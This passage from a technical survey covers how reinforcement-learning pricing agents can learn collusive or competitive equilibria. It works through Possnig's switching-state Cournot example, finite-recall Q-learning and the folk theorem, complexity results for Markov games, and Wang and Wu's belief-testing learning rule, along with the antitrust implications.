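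With the switching state, both probabilities equal the probability of a low price, so extra output raises them together. Suppose the random part of the price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.95. At the Nash equilibrium, the probability of a low price is one half and rises with output at a rate of about 0.80 per unit. D is then 3.03 and b + D is 2.53, so the agents will not learn to play Nash. If the standard deviation is 1.5, D is only 1.01 and the Nash equilibrium is stable. In this example, a more precise price signal makes the competitive outcome unstable once the standard deviation falls below about 1.01.

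Suppose the rival starts producing 0.1 less in A and 0.1 more in B. A is now the more profitable state. With the switching state, a firm in A gains by staying there, which requires avoiding a low price, so it produces less. A firm in B gains by moving to A, which requires a low price, so it produces more. The best response is to produce about 0.25 less in A and 0.25 more in B. This is a larger change than the rival's in the same direction, and the rival responds to it in turn.

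With the last-price state, the same disturbance also makes A more profitable, but now a low price leads to A from either state. The firm therefore wants low prices in both states, and its best response is to produce about 0.35 more in A and 0.25 more in B. The difference between its outputs in the two states is half the rival's and in the opposite direction, so the difference shrinks to zero over time.

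### The collusive equilibrium

With the switching state, the firms in this example have a collusive equilibrium in which each produces 4 − a in state A and 4 + a in state B. In A, an extra unit would raise a firm's current profit at a rate of 3a. It would also raise the probability of a low price and so of moving to B, where discounted profits are lower by 8a. These effects balance if an extra unit raises the probability of a low price at a rate of 3/(8 × 0.95), or about 0.395. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives a ≈ 0.30:

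| | Output per firm | Average price | Probability of a low price | Share of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3.70 | 4.59 | 12% | 88% |
| State B | 4.30 | 3.41 | 88% | 12% |

Each firm earns an average of 16.7 a period, compared with 16 at the Nash equilibrium and 18 under full collusion. All eigenvalues of the linearised equation lie between −1.8 and −0.2, so this collusive equilibrium is stable and agents can learn it. If the standard deviation exceeds 1.01, output never affects the probability of a low price strongly enough to sustain the collusive equilibrium, which disappears at the same point where the Nash equilibrium becomes stable.

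The firms punish each other much as they would under win-stay, lose-shift. A low price in A sends both firms to B, where they overproduce. This usually causes another low price, which sends them back to A. A firm that produced less in B to earn more would make a high price more likely and so prolong the punishment. But the firms also punish each other after a low price that neither caused, which is partly why they fall short of full collusion. The labels A and B are arbitrary, so there is a second equilibrium in which the firms produce less in B than in A.

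Possnig proves more generally that, for a broad class of price distributions and suitable costs, there is a switching state that makes the Nash equilibrium unstable for sufficiently patient agents and allows a symmetric collusive equilibrium. In the same markets, Nash is the only symmetric equilibrium under the last-price state. Whether agents can learn the collusive equilibrium depends on whether it is stable, which the instability of Nash does not guarantee. The paper gives a simple sufficient condition for stability, but it never holds because it would require the price in the low-output state to be below marginal cost. In practice, one has to compute the eigenvalues to check stability.

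Two state values can be enough for effective collusion. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti proved in 1986 and 1990 that when firms see only a noisy public price, the best equilibrium in which all firms always act alike can switch between two levels of output. Possnig shows that, with well-chosen cutoffs, an equilibrium using the switching state earns at least about as much as the best such equilibrium in versions of the game with a fine grid of outputs. Agents can learn the switching-state equilibrium if it is also stable.

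### What the simulations test

In the example from Possnig's 2023 version, b is −0.5 and D is 2.28, so Nash is unstable under the switching state. Each firm produces 1.58 units at the Nash equilibrium. At a collusive equilibrium, each produces 1.52 units in the collusive state, only about 4 percent below Nash, and 1.94 in the punishment state, 23 percent above Nash. In 96 runs that began close to Nash, agents with the last-price state stayed there. All agents with the switching state left, and most were near one of the two collusive equilibria after 25,000 periods.

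A larger test in the online appendix used 960 runs of a million periods each, with random starting policies and a discount factor of 0.98. With the last-price state, every run ended near Nash. With a switching state, 99.8 percent ended near the collusive equilibrium, and the rest ended near another symmetric equilibrium in which output hardly differed between the states. Even when runs with this state started within about 1 percent of Nash, 98.1 percent ended near the collusive equilibrium.

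These runs suggest that the collusive equilibrium attracts agents from almost every starting point, which the theorems do not show. But the simulated agents did not have to train a critic, because they used the true value of every action against the rival's current policy. The runs therefore test the differential equation, not whether real software could estimate those values. The runs also used the price ranges for triggering a switch that Possnig had found gave the agents the highest profits. Firms that chose their software without collusion in mind would be unlikely to pick those ranges.

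The model does not explain where the state comes from. Whoever sets up the agents chooses it, and all the agents must observe the same state. If one firm's program were in A while its rival's was in B, one would punish while the other held back. Possnig suggests that future work could treat the choice of state as a game between the firms, but this would require knowing how likely each outcome is, not just whether it is possible.

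Simulated Q-learners can also collude when they must rely on noisy prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that such agents start price wars after they observe low prices, whether a rival or weak demand caused them. These wars are harshest at first and gradually fade, a pattern that requires more than the two output levels in the switching equilibrium.

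The last-price result is consistent with the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found in their original experiment, although their agents also remembered one period. Those agents saw both firms' exact prices, which let them distinguish a price cut from bad luck. The last-price state has two values and contains only a noisy signal of what both firms did together. A stable Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out stable collusive equilibria.

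### Limits on data and competition among software providers

The latest version of this work, *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026), turns to firms that set prices. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for agents to learn Nash equilibria in a repeated Bertrand game. What the agents observe and market conditions together determine whether the outcome is competitive or collusive. The paper then evaluates two policies: limiting the data that pricing algorithms may use and imposing competition among software providers.

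The 2024 condition for instability extends to other games with smooth payoffs, including price competition. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a firm's best response is to raise its price when its rival does, and the slope b at the Nash equilibrium is about 0.42. With a two-valued state, Nash would be unstable if D were above 0.58 or below −1.42. The slope pushes the two firms' policies in the same direction, so a smaller state-driven term than in the Cournot example can move both away from Nash together.

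In the 2023 version of the paper, Possnig suggested that antitrust authorities might restrict the information on which algorithms base their policies. The Cournot example shows that a list of permitted data would not be enough. The last-price state and the switching state use the same input, whether the price was low, and differ only in what the program remembers. An authority would also have to regulate how the software summarises past prices.

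Making the data less precise could also help, since enough noise in the price makes the Nash equilibrium stable in the example. But a firm that sells at the market price can hardly avoid seeing it, so it is easier to imagine limiting the precision of data about rivals' prices.

An authority that knows demand, the firms' costs and the state their programs use could also use the stability condition to calculate whether agents of this kind could learn a given equilibrium. This test requires more information than Eschenbaum and Meylahn's audit of strategy graphs, but the authority can run it before the programs have learned anything.

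Competition among software providers could make collusion harder, because the collusive equilibrium needs a common state. A single provider can easily give all its clients the same state. Two providers that receive identical price data may summarise them differently, and their clients' programs would then punish at different times. Competition would hinder collusion less if all providers sold similar designs.

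American antitrust law does not necessarily prohibit a provider from supplying such a common signal. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, considers a provider that pools its subscribers' data and sends them the results without checking whether they charge the prices it recommends. Courts would have to treat this as an exchange of information, which is usually not illegal in itself, though it can support other evidence of price fixing.

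## Q-learners with finite recall: local convergence and the folk theorem

Possnig's theorems assume critics that estimate every action accurately, but ordinary Q-learners have to build their estimates from their own play. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024) first studied agents that follow payoff gradients, in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*. In the March 2026 revision, retitled *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, they and a fourth author, Possnig, also study Q-learners that remember any fixed number of periods. They prove that these Q-learners can keep nearly every payoff that patient firms could sustain in theory, provided they start close enough to it.

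### What patient firms can sustain

Suppose two firms each charge a high or a low price and earn the following:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Low** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A firm that charges Low earns at least 2 whatever its rival does, and a rival that charges Low can hold it to 2, so 2 is the firm's minmax payoff. A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four cells. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, every feasible pair that gives each player more than its minmax payoff is the average payoff of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this game, the firms could earn 4 each, 3 and 4, 2.5 each by taking turns to undercut, or barely more than 2 each.

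The standard proofs of the folk theorem let players react to the entire history of play. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that limiting their memory might leave fewer equilibria. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, show that sufficiently patient players with finite memory can approximate every individually rational payoff to any desired precision. The memory length they need depends on the precision but not on the target payoff.

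Simply giving the usual strategies a long memory doesn't work. Suppose the firms take turns to undercut and both switch to Low forever if they remember any departure from this pattern. If the only departure they remember happened in the oldest period in their memory, both should charge Low. But if it would have been firm 1's turn to charge High, firm 1 can do so anyway. That period then looks like the normal pattern, the old departure drops out of memory, and the punishment ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, ending the punishment is worth giving up 2 for one period, so the punishment is not credible.

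Barlo and colleagues solve this with signalling sequences, which are runs of actions from which players can work out where they are in the plan. One such plan is a ten-period cycle in which both firms charge High seven times, both charge Low once, and firm 2 undercuts twice. Firm 1 earns 3 a period on average and firm 2 earns 4. If a firm departs from the plan, both charge Low until they remember only periods in which both charged Low. Neither firm can fake the run of High prices during a punishment, because both must charge High to produce it.

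This flexibility requires a large table. Just before the firms complete a new run of seven, they must still remember the previous run, so this plan needs at least 16 periods of memory. A Q-learner would then have 4<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, states.

*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) shows that one period of memory can be enough when firms have a rich choice of prices. Tiny differences between prices can then encode the whole history. With only two prices, one period of memory leaves just the three equilibria from the earlier analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, and the firms each earn either 4 or 2. So the claim about "nearly every payoff" holds only if the agents' memory is long enough for the payoff in question.

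### Strict equilibria

In an equilibrium with finite recall, each agent's policy depends only on the last few periods. It is a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history the agents can remember, each agent would do worse by choosing any action other than the one its policy prescribes. The condition also covers histories that never occur in equilibrium. In every row of each agent's Q-table, the best action must therefore have a strictly higher value than the second-best.

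With one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.9, all three equilibria of the pricing game are strict. Their Q-values for High and Low are:

| Last period | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Always Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both High | 40 / 39.2 | 40 / 23 | 18 / 20 |
| One High, one Low | 34.2 / 38 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 20 |
| Both Low | 40 / 39.2 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 20 |
| Smallest gap | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

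At a discount factor of exactly one half, two win-stay, lose-shift players would value High and Low equally after both charged High. Their strategies would still form an equilibrium, but not a strict one, so the slightest error in an estimate could make them undercut.

Some of Barlo and colleagues' equilibria are not strict. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues make them all strict by extending each punishment by one period, which adds at most a few periods to the memory. The resulting equilibria still come close to any payoff the folk theorem covers.

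### The theorem for Q-learners

The agents learn independently, each with its own table. On the n-th visit to an entry, the learning rate is γ/n, and in period t each agent explores with probability γ/t. The same small number γ therefore controls both learning and exploration. Let Q\* be the table of correct values at a strict equilibrium with finite recall, and π\* the equilibrium policies. Theorem 4.1 states that for any tolerated probability of failure η, there is a neighbourhood of Q\* such that agents that start inside it, with γ small enough, satisfy

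$$\Pr\big(\text{the agents' greedy policies equal } \pi^* \text{ in every period}\big) \ge 1-\eta$$

Their discounted payoffs are then also close to the equilibrium payoffs.

In the proof, the neighbourhood contains all tables in which every entry differs from its correct value by at most a quarter of the smallest gap. For win-stay, lose-shift in the example, this is 0.2. The proof then shows that, with high probability, no error ever exceeds half the gap, or 0.4. If the correct values are 40 and 39.2, errors of less than 0.4 cannot reverse their order, so the agents keep playing their equilibrium policies even as their estimates change. Strictness thus removes the problem of non-stationarity, because each agent faces a rival whose behaviour stays the same.

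To see why the errors stay small, suppose all errors are at most 0.4 and the rival does not explore. An agent's reward is then the same as in equilibrium, so the only error in its new observation comes from its estimate of the next state's value. The agent discounts that value by 0.9, so the observation is off by at most 0.36. An estimate that is off by 0.4 therefore moves towards its correct value by at least 0.04 times the learning rate.

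If the rival explores, the observation could be off by as much as 50, the highest discounted payoff in the game. One such error can undo the progress of 50/0.04 = 1,250 ordinary visits. The proof therefore uses a γ small enough that the rival is unlikely to explore during the first 1,250 visits to a state, or twice within 1,250 visits to the same state.

### Histories that hardly ever occur

Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires agents to try every action in every state infinitely often, but agents near a strict equilibrium do not. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, they nearly always charge High, and a state with one High and one Low price arises only after an accident. To update its estimate for charging High in that state, an agent needs a second accident shortly after the first. The probability of this falls roughly as 1/t², which has a finite sum, so the agent makes only finitely many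 such updates and may never make one. Its estimate therefore need not converge to the correct value of 34.2.

The proof does not need the agent to update every entry. An entry that the agent never updates keeps its initial error, which is small by assumption, and an entry that it does update stays within the limit for the reasons above. The assumption about the starting table replaces exploration, but it requires the agents to start with nearly correct values for punishments that they may never carry out.

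The theorem also doesn't show how agents could find the equilibrium, only that they probably keep playing it once they start. Every table in the neighbourhood already ranks the equilibrium action first in every state, so the agents play the equilibrium policy from the first period.

The required γ is tiny as well. For win-stay, lose-shift in the example and a failure probability of 5 percent, the proof's bound on γ is about 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The chance that either agent explores at all in a billion periods is then about 0.02 percent, and a billion updates move an estimate only about 0.01 percent of the way to a fixed target. The bound is certainly loose. With γ = 0.001, a single accident could change an estimate by at most 0.05, so several would have to coincide to do any harm. But even with this larger γ, a billion updates would move an estimate only about 2 percent of the way, so the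 agents would learn too little to be likely to lose a policy they already have.

### Gradient learning in episodes

For gradient-type learners, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove something closer to learning in the usual sense. Each agent starts with a probability distribution over complete plans, where a plan gives a price for every history that the agent can remember. The agents play the repeated game until it ends at random, adjust their probabilities, and start a new episode. Under q-replicator dynamics, an agent changes the probability π<sub>a</sub> of plan a in proportion to

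$$\pi_a^{\,q}\left(V_a-\frac{\sum_b \pi_b^{\,q}\,V_b}{\sum_b \pi_b^{\,q}}\right)$$

where V<sub>a</sub> is the plan's expected payoff against the rivals' current strategies. Plans that do better than a weighted average become more likely. The parameter q determines how much the current probabilities matter. With q = 0 the agent follows the ordinary payoff gradient, q = 1 gives the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, and q = 2 gives log-barrier dynamics.

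Suppose an agent chooses a plan worth 40 with probability 0.9 and one worth 39.2 with probability 0.1. The expression for the better plan is 0.4 for q = 0, 0.072 for q = 1 and about 0.008 for q = 2. The better plan's probability rises in all three cases, but with a higher q the agent is slower to give up a plan it already rarely uses.

The agents don't need to know these payoffs, because REINFORCE, a standard method, estimates the gradient from an agent's own strategy and the total reward it received in an episode. The theorem holds for noisy estimates if their errors meet certain bounds and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

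If the agents start near a strict equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge with high probability to policies that produce the equilibrium's behaviour. Here they can start with some probability on the wrong plans and learn to abandon them. The proof again relies on strictness, because a firm that departs alone from a strict equilibrium always loses. Joint departures might be profitable, but they are too rare near the equilibrium to reverse the direction of learning. If each of two firms departs 1 percent of the time, they depart together only once in 10,000 times.

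Two strategies that differ only after histories that never occur earn the same payoff, so an agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to a class of strategies that prescribe the same behaviour after every history that does occur.

Some strategies in this class are not equilibria. Suppose both firms always charge Low, and firm 2 replaces its strategy with tit-for-tat, starting with Low. Both still charge Low in every period. But if firm 1 now switched to High, it would earn nothing for one period and 4 in every later period. For a collusive equilibrium, the class likewise includes a pair of strategies that charge High after every history and so never punish a deviation. The theorem therefore guarantees the prices that the agents charge, but not how they would respond to a deviation.

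Episodes also limit what the result implies for markets. Firms would have to hold their strategies fixed during an episode and then restart with no history, whereas competing sellers normally continue from their previous prices.

### When firms cannot see each other's prices

Under imperfect monitoring, agents observe signals instead of their rivals' actions. If all agents see the same signal, the history of signals can serve as the state. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend their results to strict equilibria that are based on such public histories and need only finite recall. The payoffs agents can learn then depend on how much the signals reveal, and the range may be smaller than in the folk theorem.

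For Q-learners, this extension takes more than relabelling the states. The proof relies on current prices fully determining the next state, so an observation is badly wrong only if a rival explores. With random signals, the next state varies even if nobody explores, and the proof would have to show that the resulting errors average out.

The difference from standard theory is larger when signals are private. The usual solution concept is then sequential equilibrium, in which players form beliefs about what others have seen and update them every period. Agents with finite recall forget information that those beliefs depend on, so they may be unable to represent such an equilibrium. They can also learn strategies that are not sequential equilibria.

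For example, suppose both firms play win-stay, lose-shift, and each receives a private signal of the other's price that is occasionally wrong after both charge High. In the first period, firm 1 charges High and receives the signal "Low". The rival's strategy starts with High, so the signal must be wrong, and firm 1 should charge High again. If firm 1 instead charges Low in the first period and High in the second, and then receives the signal "Low", its rival is probably punishing it, so firm 1 should charge Low.

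With one period of memory, firm 1 cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both it has just charged High and received "Low". For a range of small error rates, always responding with Low is its best available rule. The pair is then a strict equilibrium among strategies with one period of memory, and gradient-type agents can learn it, even though an agent with a longer memory would sometimes do better.

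The results also cover agents with any finite set of internal states, not just a record of the last few periods. Possnig's switching state, for example, has only two values but depends on events arbitrarily far in the past. Agents with such states can sustain a substantially different set of strategies from agents with finite recall.

### Which payoff from ordinary starting values?

Calvano and colleagues start their agents with values that are correct against a rival who chooses at random. In the pricing game, agents that start this way value High at 33.5 and Low at 35 in every state. These values differ from those for win-stay, lose-shift by up to 6.5, but the proof allows only 0.2. They differ from those for both grim trigger and always Low by up to 15.5, where the proof allows 0.5. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether these agents will collude or compete.

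Xu and Zhao write that convergence in the folk-theorem result is local because it requires specific initial conditions and small enough learning rates, whereas their own stateless agents reach the Nash equilibrium from any starting estimates. This difference arises partly because exploration fades in the folk-theorem result but never stops in Xu and Zhao's model.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence result is local and argue that nothing stronger is possible outside a limited class of games. Their argument is reasonable for agents whose exploration fades. If agents that start near any one of several equilibria stay near it, no single equilibrium can attract agents from every starting point.

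The theorems don't support their broader conclusion that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" the regions around strict equilibria and that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning". Always charging Low is also a strict equilibrium, so the same reasoning would make competition just as inherent. And proving that agents stay in a region doesn't establish how often they enter it.

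Simulations suggest that Q-learners seldom enter such regions. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes an experiment that trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each in the market of Calvano and colleagues, and then calculated each agent's exact best response to its partner. In 1,023 pairs, at least one agent could have gained by deviating, and the best deviation raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. The Q-learning theorem requires a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues' pairs hardly ever reached one either.

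High prices can also persist without any equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* proves this for Q-learners that remember one period and stop exploring at a fixed date. Suppose that, when they stop, each agent in the pricing game values High above Low, both after the latest prices and after a period in which both agents charged High. Suppose also that neither values Low at more than 40 after such a period. Both will then charge High forever. Their estimates for Low could be far too small, but they never correct them because they never charge Low again.

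Agents can reach this position from a table of zeros. If both happen to charge High throughout the exploration phase, they never discover that undercutting is profitable. The paper gives an explicit lower bound on the probability of this path, which shrinks with each additional exploration period. The same proof works for Low, so chance during exploration can lock the agents into either price.

Predicting which outcome is likely requires knowing how large a set of starting tables leads to each equilibrium, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest as future work. The neighbourhoods in their proof are a poor guide to these sizes, because the true regions may be much larger. In the example, grim trigger and always Low have neighbourhoods of the same size, yet simulated Q-learners hardly ever learn grim trigger. So far, probabilities of reaching each equilibrium are available only for special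 cases such as batched learning, which *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* applies to two simple pricing environments.

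## General Markov games: hardness results and a rule that selects collusion

The agents in the last few sections play repeated games, where the state only records past play. In a general Markov game, the state can also affect the payoff of each action, as a firm's stock or current demand does. Equilibria of such games can be very hard to learn or to compute directly. Even so, Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that agents with a particular learning rule spend almost all their time near an equilibrium. In repeated Cournot competition, that equilibrium is collusive.

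### No-regret learning in one-shot games

An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that always cooperate each earn 3 a period. Each could have earned 5 by always defecting, so its regret is 2 a period. A no-regret rule reduces regret per period to zero in the long run, whatever the rivals do.

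One such rule is exponential weights, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. According to Hartline, its expected regret per period after n periods is at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

where k is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and h. With 15 prices, the bound after 10,000 periods is 3.3 percent of the highest one-period profit. The agent has to know what the prices it did not charge would have earned. For a version that sees only its own profit, the bound is about 17 percent after 10,000 periods and 1.7 percent after a million.

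The actions of no-regret agents may keep cycling, but their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator picked a past period at random and told each player to repeat its action from that period, no player would do better by ignoring the mediator and committing to one action. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to defection is better than following any advice to cooperate, so only mutual defection qualifies. Stateless no-regret agents therefore compete. The Q-learners in Banchio and Mantegazza's equations can keep cooperating only because their regret does not vanish.

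### Why states make equilibria hard to find

In a Markov game, an action also affects the next state, so an agent has to compare whole policies. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium gives each state a joint distribution over actions that stays the same at every date. No player can raise its discounted payoff by ignoring the actions drawn for it and following its own policy. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that computing even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is among the hardest problems in the class.

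The result holds even for two players who take turns. Only one of them acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

| What to compute | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game | Polynomial time |
| The same for a Markov game, if behaviour may depend on the date | Polynomial time |
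| The same for a Markov game, if behaviour must be stationary | PPAD-hard |

Equilibria are easier to compute when behaviour can depend on the date, because payoffs far in the future hardly count. One can cut the game off, solve the last period as a one-shot game, use the resulting values to solve the period before, and work back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.95, cutting the game off after 92 periods gives an error of about 1 percent. A stationary policy has no last period to start from, and it must be an equilibrium given the future values it produces itself. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that lets agents learn a date-dependent equilibrium of an unknown game in polynomial time, provided they share a source of random numbers.

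The hardness result still stands. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates it, and *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to games in which a single player controls the state. No-regret learning is efficient in those games, but the recommendations it produces depend on a random seed drawn at the start as well as on the current state. Both hardness results assume that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, which is widely believed but unproved. If the equilibrium has to hold only on average over starting states, hardness at a constant level of accuracy depends on a further conjecture.

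The hardness results matter for markets in which stock, capacity or demand changes what firms can earn. They don't explain why proofs about repeated pricing games are hard. When the state only records past prices, one can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game and play it in every state. No deviation then affects the future, so none is profitable. Finding an equilibrium is therefore easy, and the hard part is showing which one the agents learn.

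No-regret learning also becomes intractable in general Markov games. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether agents that independently run the same efficient algorithm can each keep their regret low. Regret here means the gain from switching to the best policy. If PPAD problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for two players restricted to policies that depend only on the current state and date, even if its designer knows the game. A slightly stronger assumption gives the same result for three players with arbitrary policies. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes the agents need grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power they have. These results concern the worst game in a large class, so particular markets may be much easier.

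### Learning without knowing the rivals' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's behaviour and its own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Pricing programs that do not know their rivals' profits are uncoupled, and so are Q-learners with separate tables. In an older result that applies even without states, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

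One of their examples has three players with two actions each, and each player wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A rule that always converges must leave player 1 at 0.51 in the changed game. But player 1's adjustments cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own deviations. The diagonal entries in the linearised equations are then all zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts. The equilibrium is therefore not stable in the sense that the proof requires.

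*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) uses randomness and memory to get around this problem. Each player looks at the last two periods. If everybody repeated their actions and the player's own action was a best reply, the player repeats it. Otherwise it picks an action at random. In any stage game with a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), play eventually reaches one and stays there. One period of memory is not enough in general, because players check whether they are in equilibrium by seeing whether everybody repeated their actions. They use memory to find the stage game's equilibrium rather than to reward and punish each other.

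The rule works by exhaustive search. In a game with a single pure equilibrium, two firms with 15 prices would need roughly 50,000 periods to play that equilibrium twice in a row, and four firms would need about 2.6 billion.

Uncoupled rules without such a search converge in some special classes of games. These include two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and two-player potential games, in which a single function tracks each player's gain from changing its action. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in both classes a player's own payoffs carry information about the other's. The rules also converge in games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions. Efficient algorithms can also learn Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum Markov games.

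The one-shot prisoner's dilemma belongs to the third class because defection is dominant. With one period of memory, always defecting is no longer dominant, because a patient agent earns more by cooperating with some rivals, such as one that plays grim trigger. A repeated pricing game is also not zero-sum, since both firms gain from high prices. Koorn tried two candidates for a potential function, and both failed. Adding memory therefore takes the game out of classes where convergence is comparatively easy to prove.

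### Testing beliefs about a rival's policy

Wang and Wu's learning rule is uncoupled and relies on random search. Each agent holds a belief about every rival's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, rounded to a multiple of 1/M. It knows how the game works, so it can calculate a best response to its belief. The response is "smooth", which means that the agent mostly takes the best action but gives every other action some small probability. Learning proceeds in epochs:

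1. During an epoch, all agents keep their policies fixed. Each records the states, its own actions and signals of what its rivals did.
2. At the end, each agent decides at random whether to test its belief. The test asks whether the rivals' actual behaviour lies within a tolerance τ of the belief in every state.
3. An agent whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. An agent whose belief passes usually keeps it, but explores with probability ξ<sup>f(V)</sup>, which here means drawing a new belief anyway.
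4. Each agent plays a smooth best response to its belief in the next epoch.

V is the discounted payoff the agent expects under its belief, f is a positive, increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that expects a higher payoff therefore explores less.

The epochs resemble the phases of batched learning. Batched learners switch to best replies, so the proof for them requires a path of best replies that leads to an equilibrium. Wang and Wu's proof doesn't require such a path, because their agents replace a failed belief with a random one, which can be any belief.

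Wang and Wu call a situation consistent when all agents' beliefs are within the tolerance. With suitable parameters, the agents' policies then form an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not contradict the hardness results, because it describes where agents spend their time in the long run and does not guarantee that they get there in polynomial time.

When policies are fixed, each agent's data come from a single unchanging process, but the observations are not independent. The policies in play determine which states occur and how often. For each state, the test compares the highest likelihood of the observed signals under any rival policy with the highest likelihood under policies close to the belief. It rejects the belief if the gap is too large in any state.

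Wang and Wu bound false rejections using the ratio of an observation's likelihood under another policy to its likelihood under the true one. This ratio averages exactly 1 in every state, so it does not matter how the agents got there. False acceptances are harder to rule out, because an agent can hold a wrong belief about a state it rarely visits. Smooth responses help because they give every action a positive probability, which makes every state recur, so a long enough epoch contains enough visits to each one.

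These epochs may have to be extremely long. In the pricing game from the last section, two firms each charge High or Low. Each earns 4 if both charge High and 2 if both charge Low. If only one charges Low, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. If the agents remember one period, see each other's prices, and take every action at least 1 percent of the time, and if wrong beliefs always miss by at least 0.1 more than the tolerance, the bound in the proof requires epochs of over two trillion periods. Much shorter epochs might well be enough, but two agents that each charge High only 1 percent of the time would still both charge High in only one of every 10,000 periods on average.

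### The worst-off agent decides

The main theorem states which consistent situations are stochastically stable, that is, keep a positive share of time as ξ goes to zero. They are those that achieve

$$\max_{\text{consistent beliefs}}\ \min_i\ f_i(V_i)$$

The agents thus end up in an approximate equilibrium where the worst-off agent, measured by its transformed value f<sub>i</sub>(V<sub>i</sub>), does as well as possible.

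In the High-Low game with patient agents, each firm earns about 2 a period if both always charge Low and about 4 if both play win-stay, lose-shift. If f converts discounted payoffs into profit per period and ξ = 0.1, then each time an agent tests a correct belief, it explores with probability 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 1 percent, at the low price and 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 0.01 percent, at the high price. A spell of high prices therefore lasts about 100 times as long as a spell of low prices. With ξ = 0.01, it lasts about 10,000 times as long.

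The lengths of these spells determine which equilibrium is selected, because agents that leave one equilibrium can reach any other. Wang and Wu assume that, from any consistent situation, a single agent can draw a new belief whose best response makes every agent's beliefs wrong. All the agents can then draw new beliefs and may move to any other equilibrium. Leaving an equilibrium therefore takes one act of exploration, most likely by the worst-off agent, and reaching a new one takes no further exploration. In Xu and Zhao's model of stateless agents, by contrast, leaving the Nash equilibrium takes two simultaneous random moves.

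For this rule to select collusion, agents need both memory and an exploration rate that depends on profits. If the exploration rate did not depend on profits, the same calculation would rank every approximate equilibrium equally, including constant low prices. Without memory, agents in a game like the prisoner's dilemma have only one equilibrium to select.

The rule does not maximise joint profit. It would select an equilibrium in which both firms earn 3.2 over one in which they earn 3 and 4. The outcome also changes if the firms use different functions f. Suppose only firm 1's agent halves its profit before applying the rule. An equilibrium that pays 3 to firm 1 and 4 to firm 2 then has a minimum of 1.5, and one that pays 4 to firm 1 and 3 to firm 2 has a minimum of 2, so the rule selects the second, which is better for firm 1. A firm can thus gain by choosing an f that gives lower values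 to the same profits. Conjeaud found that owners of memoryless Q-learners have a similar incentive to raise their agents' exploration rates.

### Longer recall and Cournot competition

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to repeated games by letting the state consist of the last L public signals. They prove that increasing L never lowers the worst-off agent's transformed value at the selected outcome, if the other learning parameters stay the same. Agents that remember L + 1 periods can ignore the oldest one and reproduce any equilibrium of agents that remember L, so the maximum is taken over all the earlier candidates and possibly more. But a longer memory doesn't always raise this value. In the High-Low game, one period of memory already lets patient firms earn about 4 each, and no equilibrium gives both of them more.

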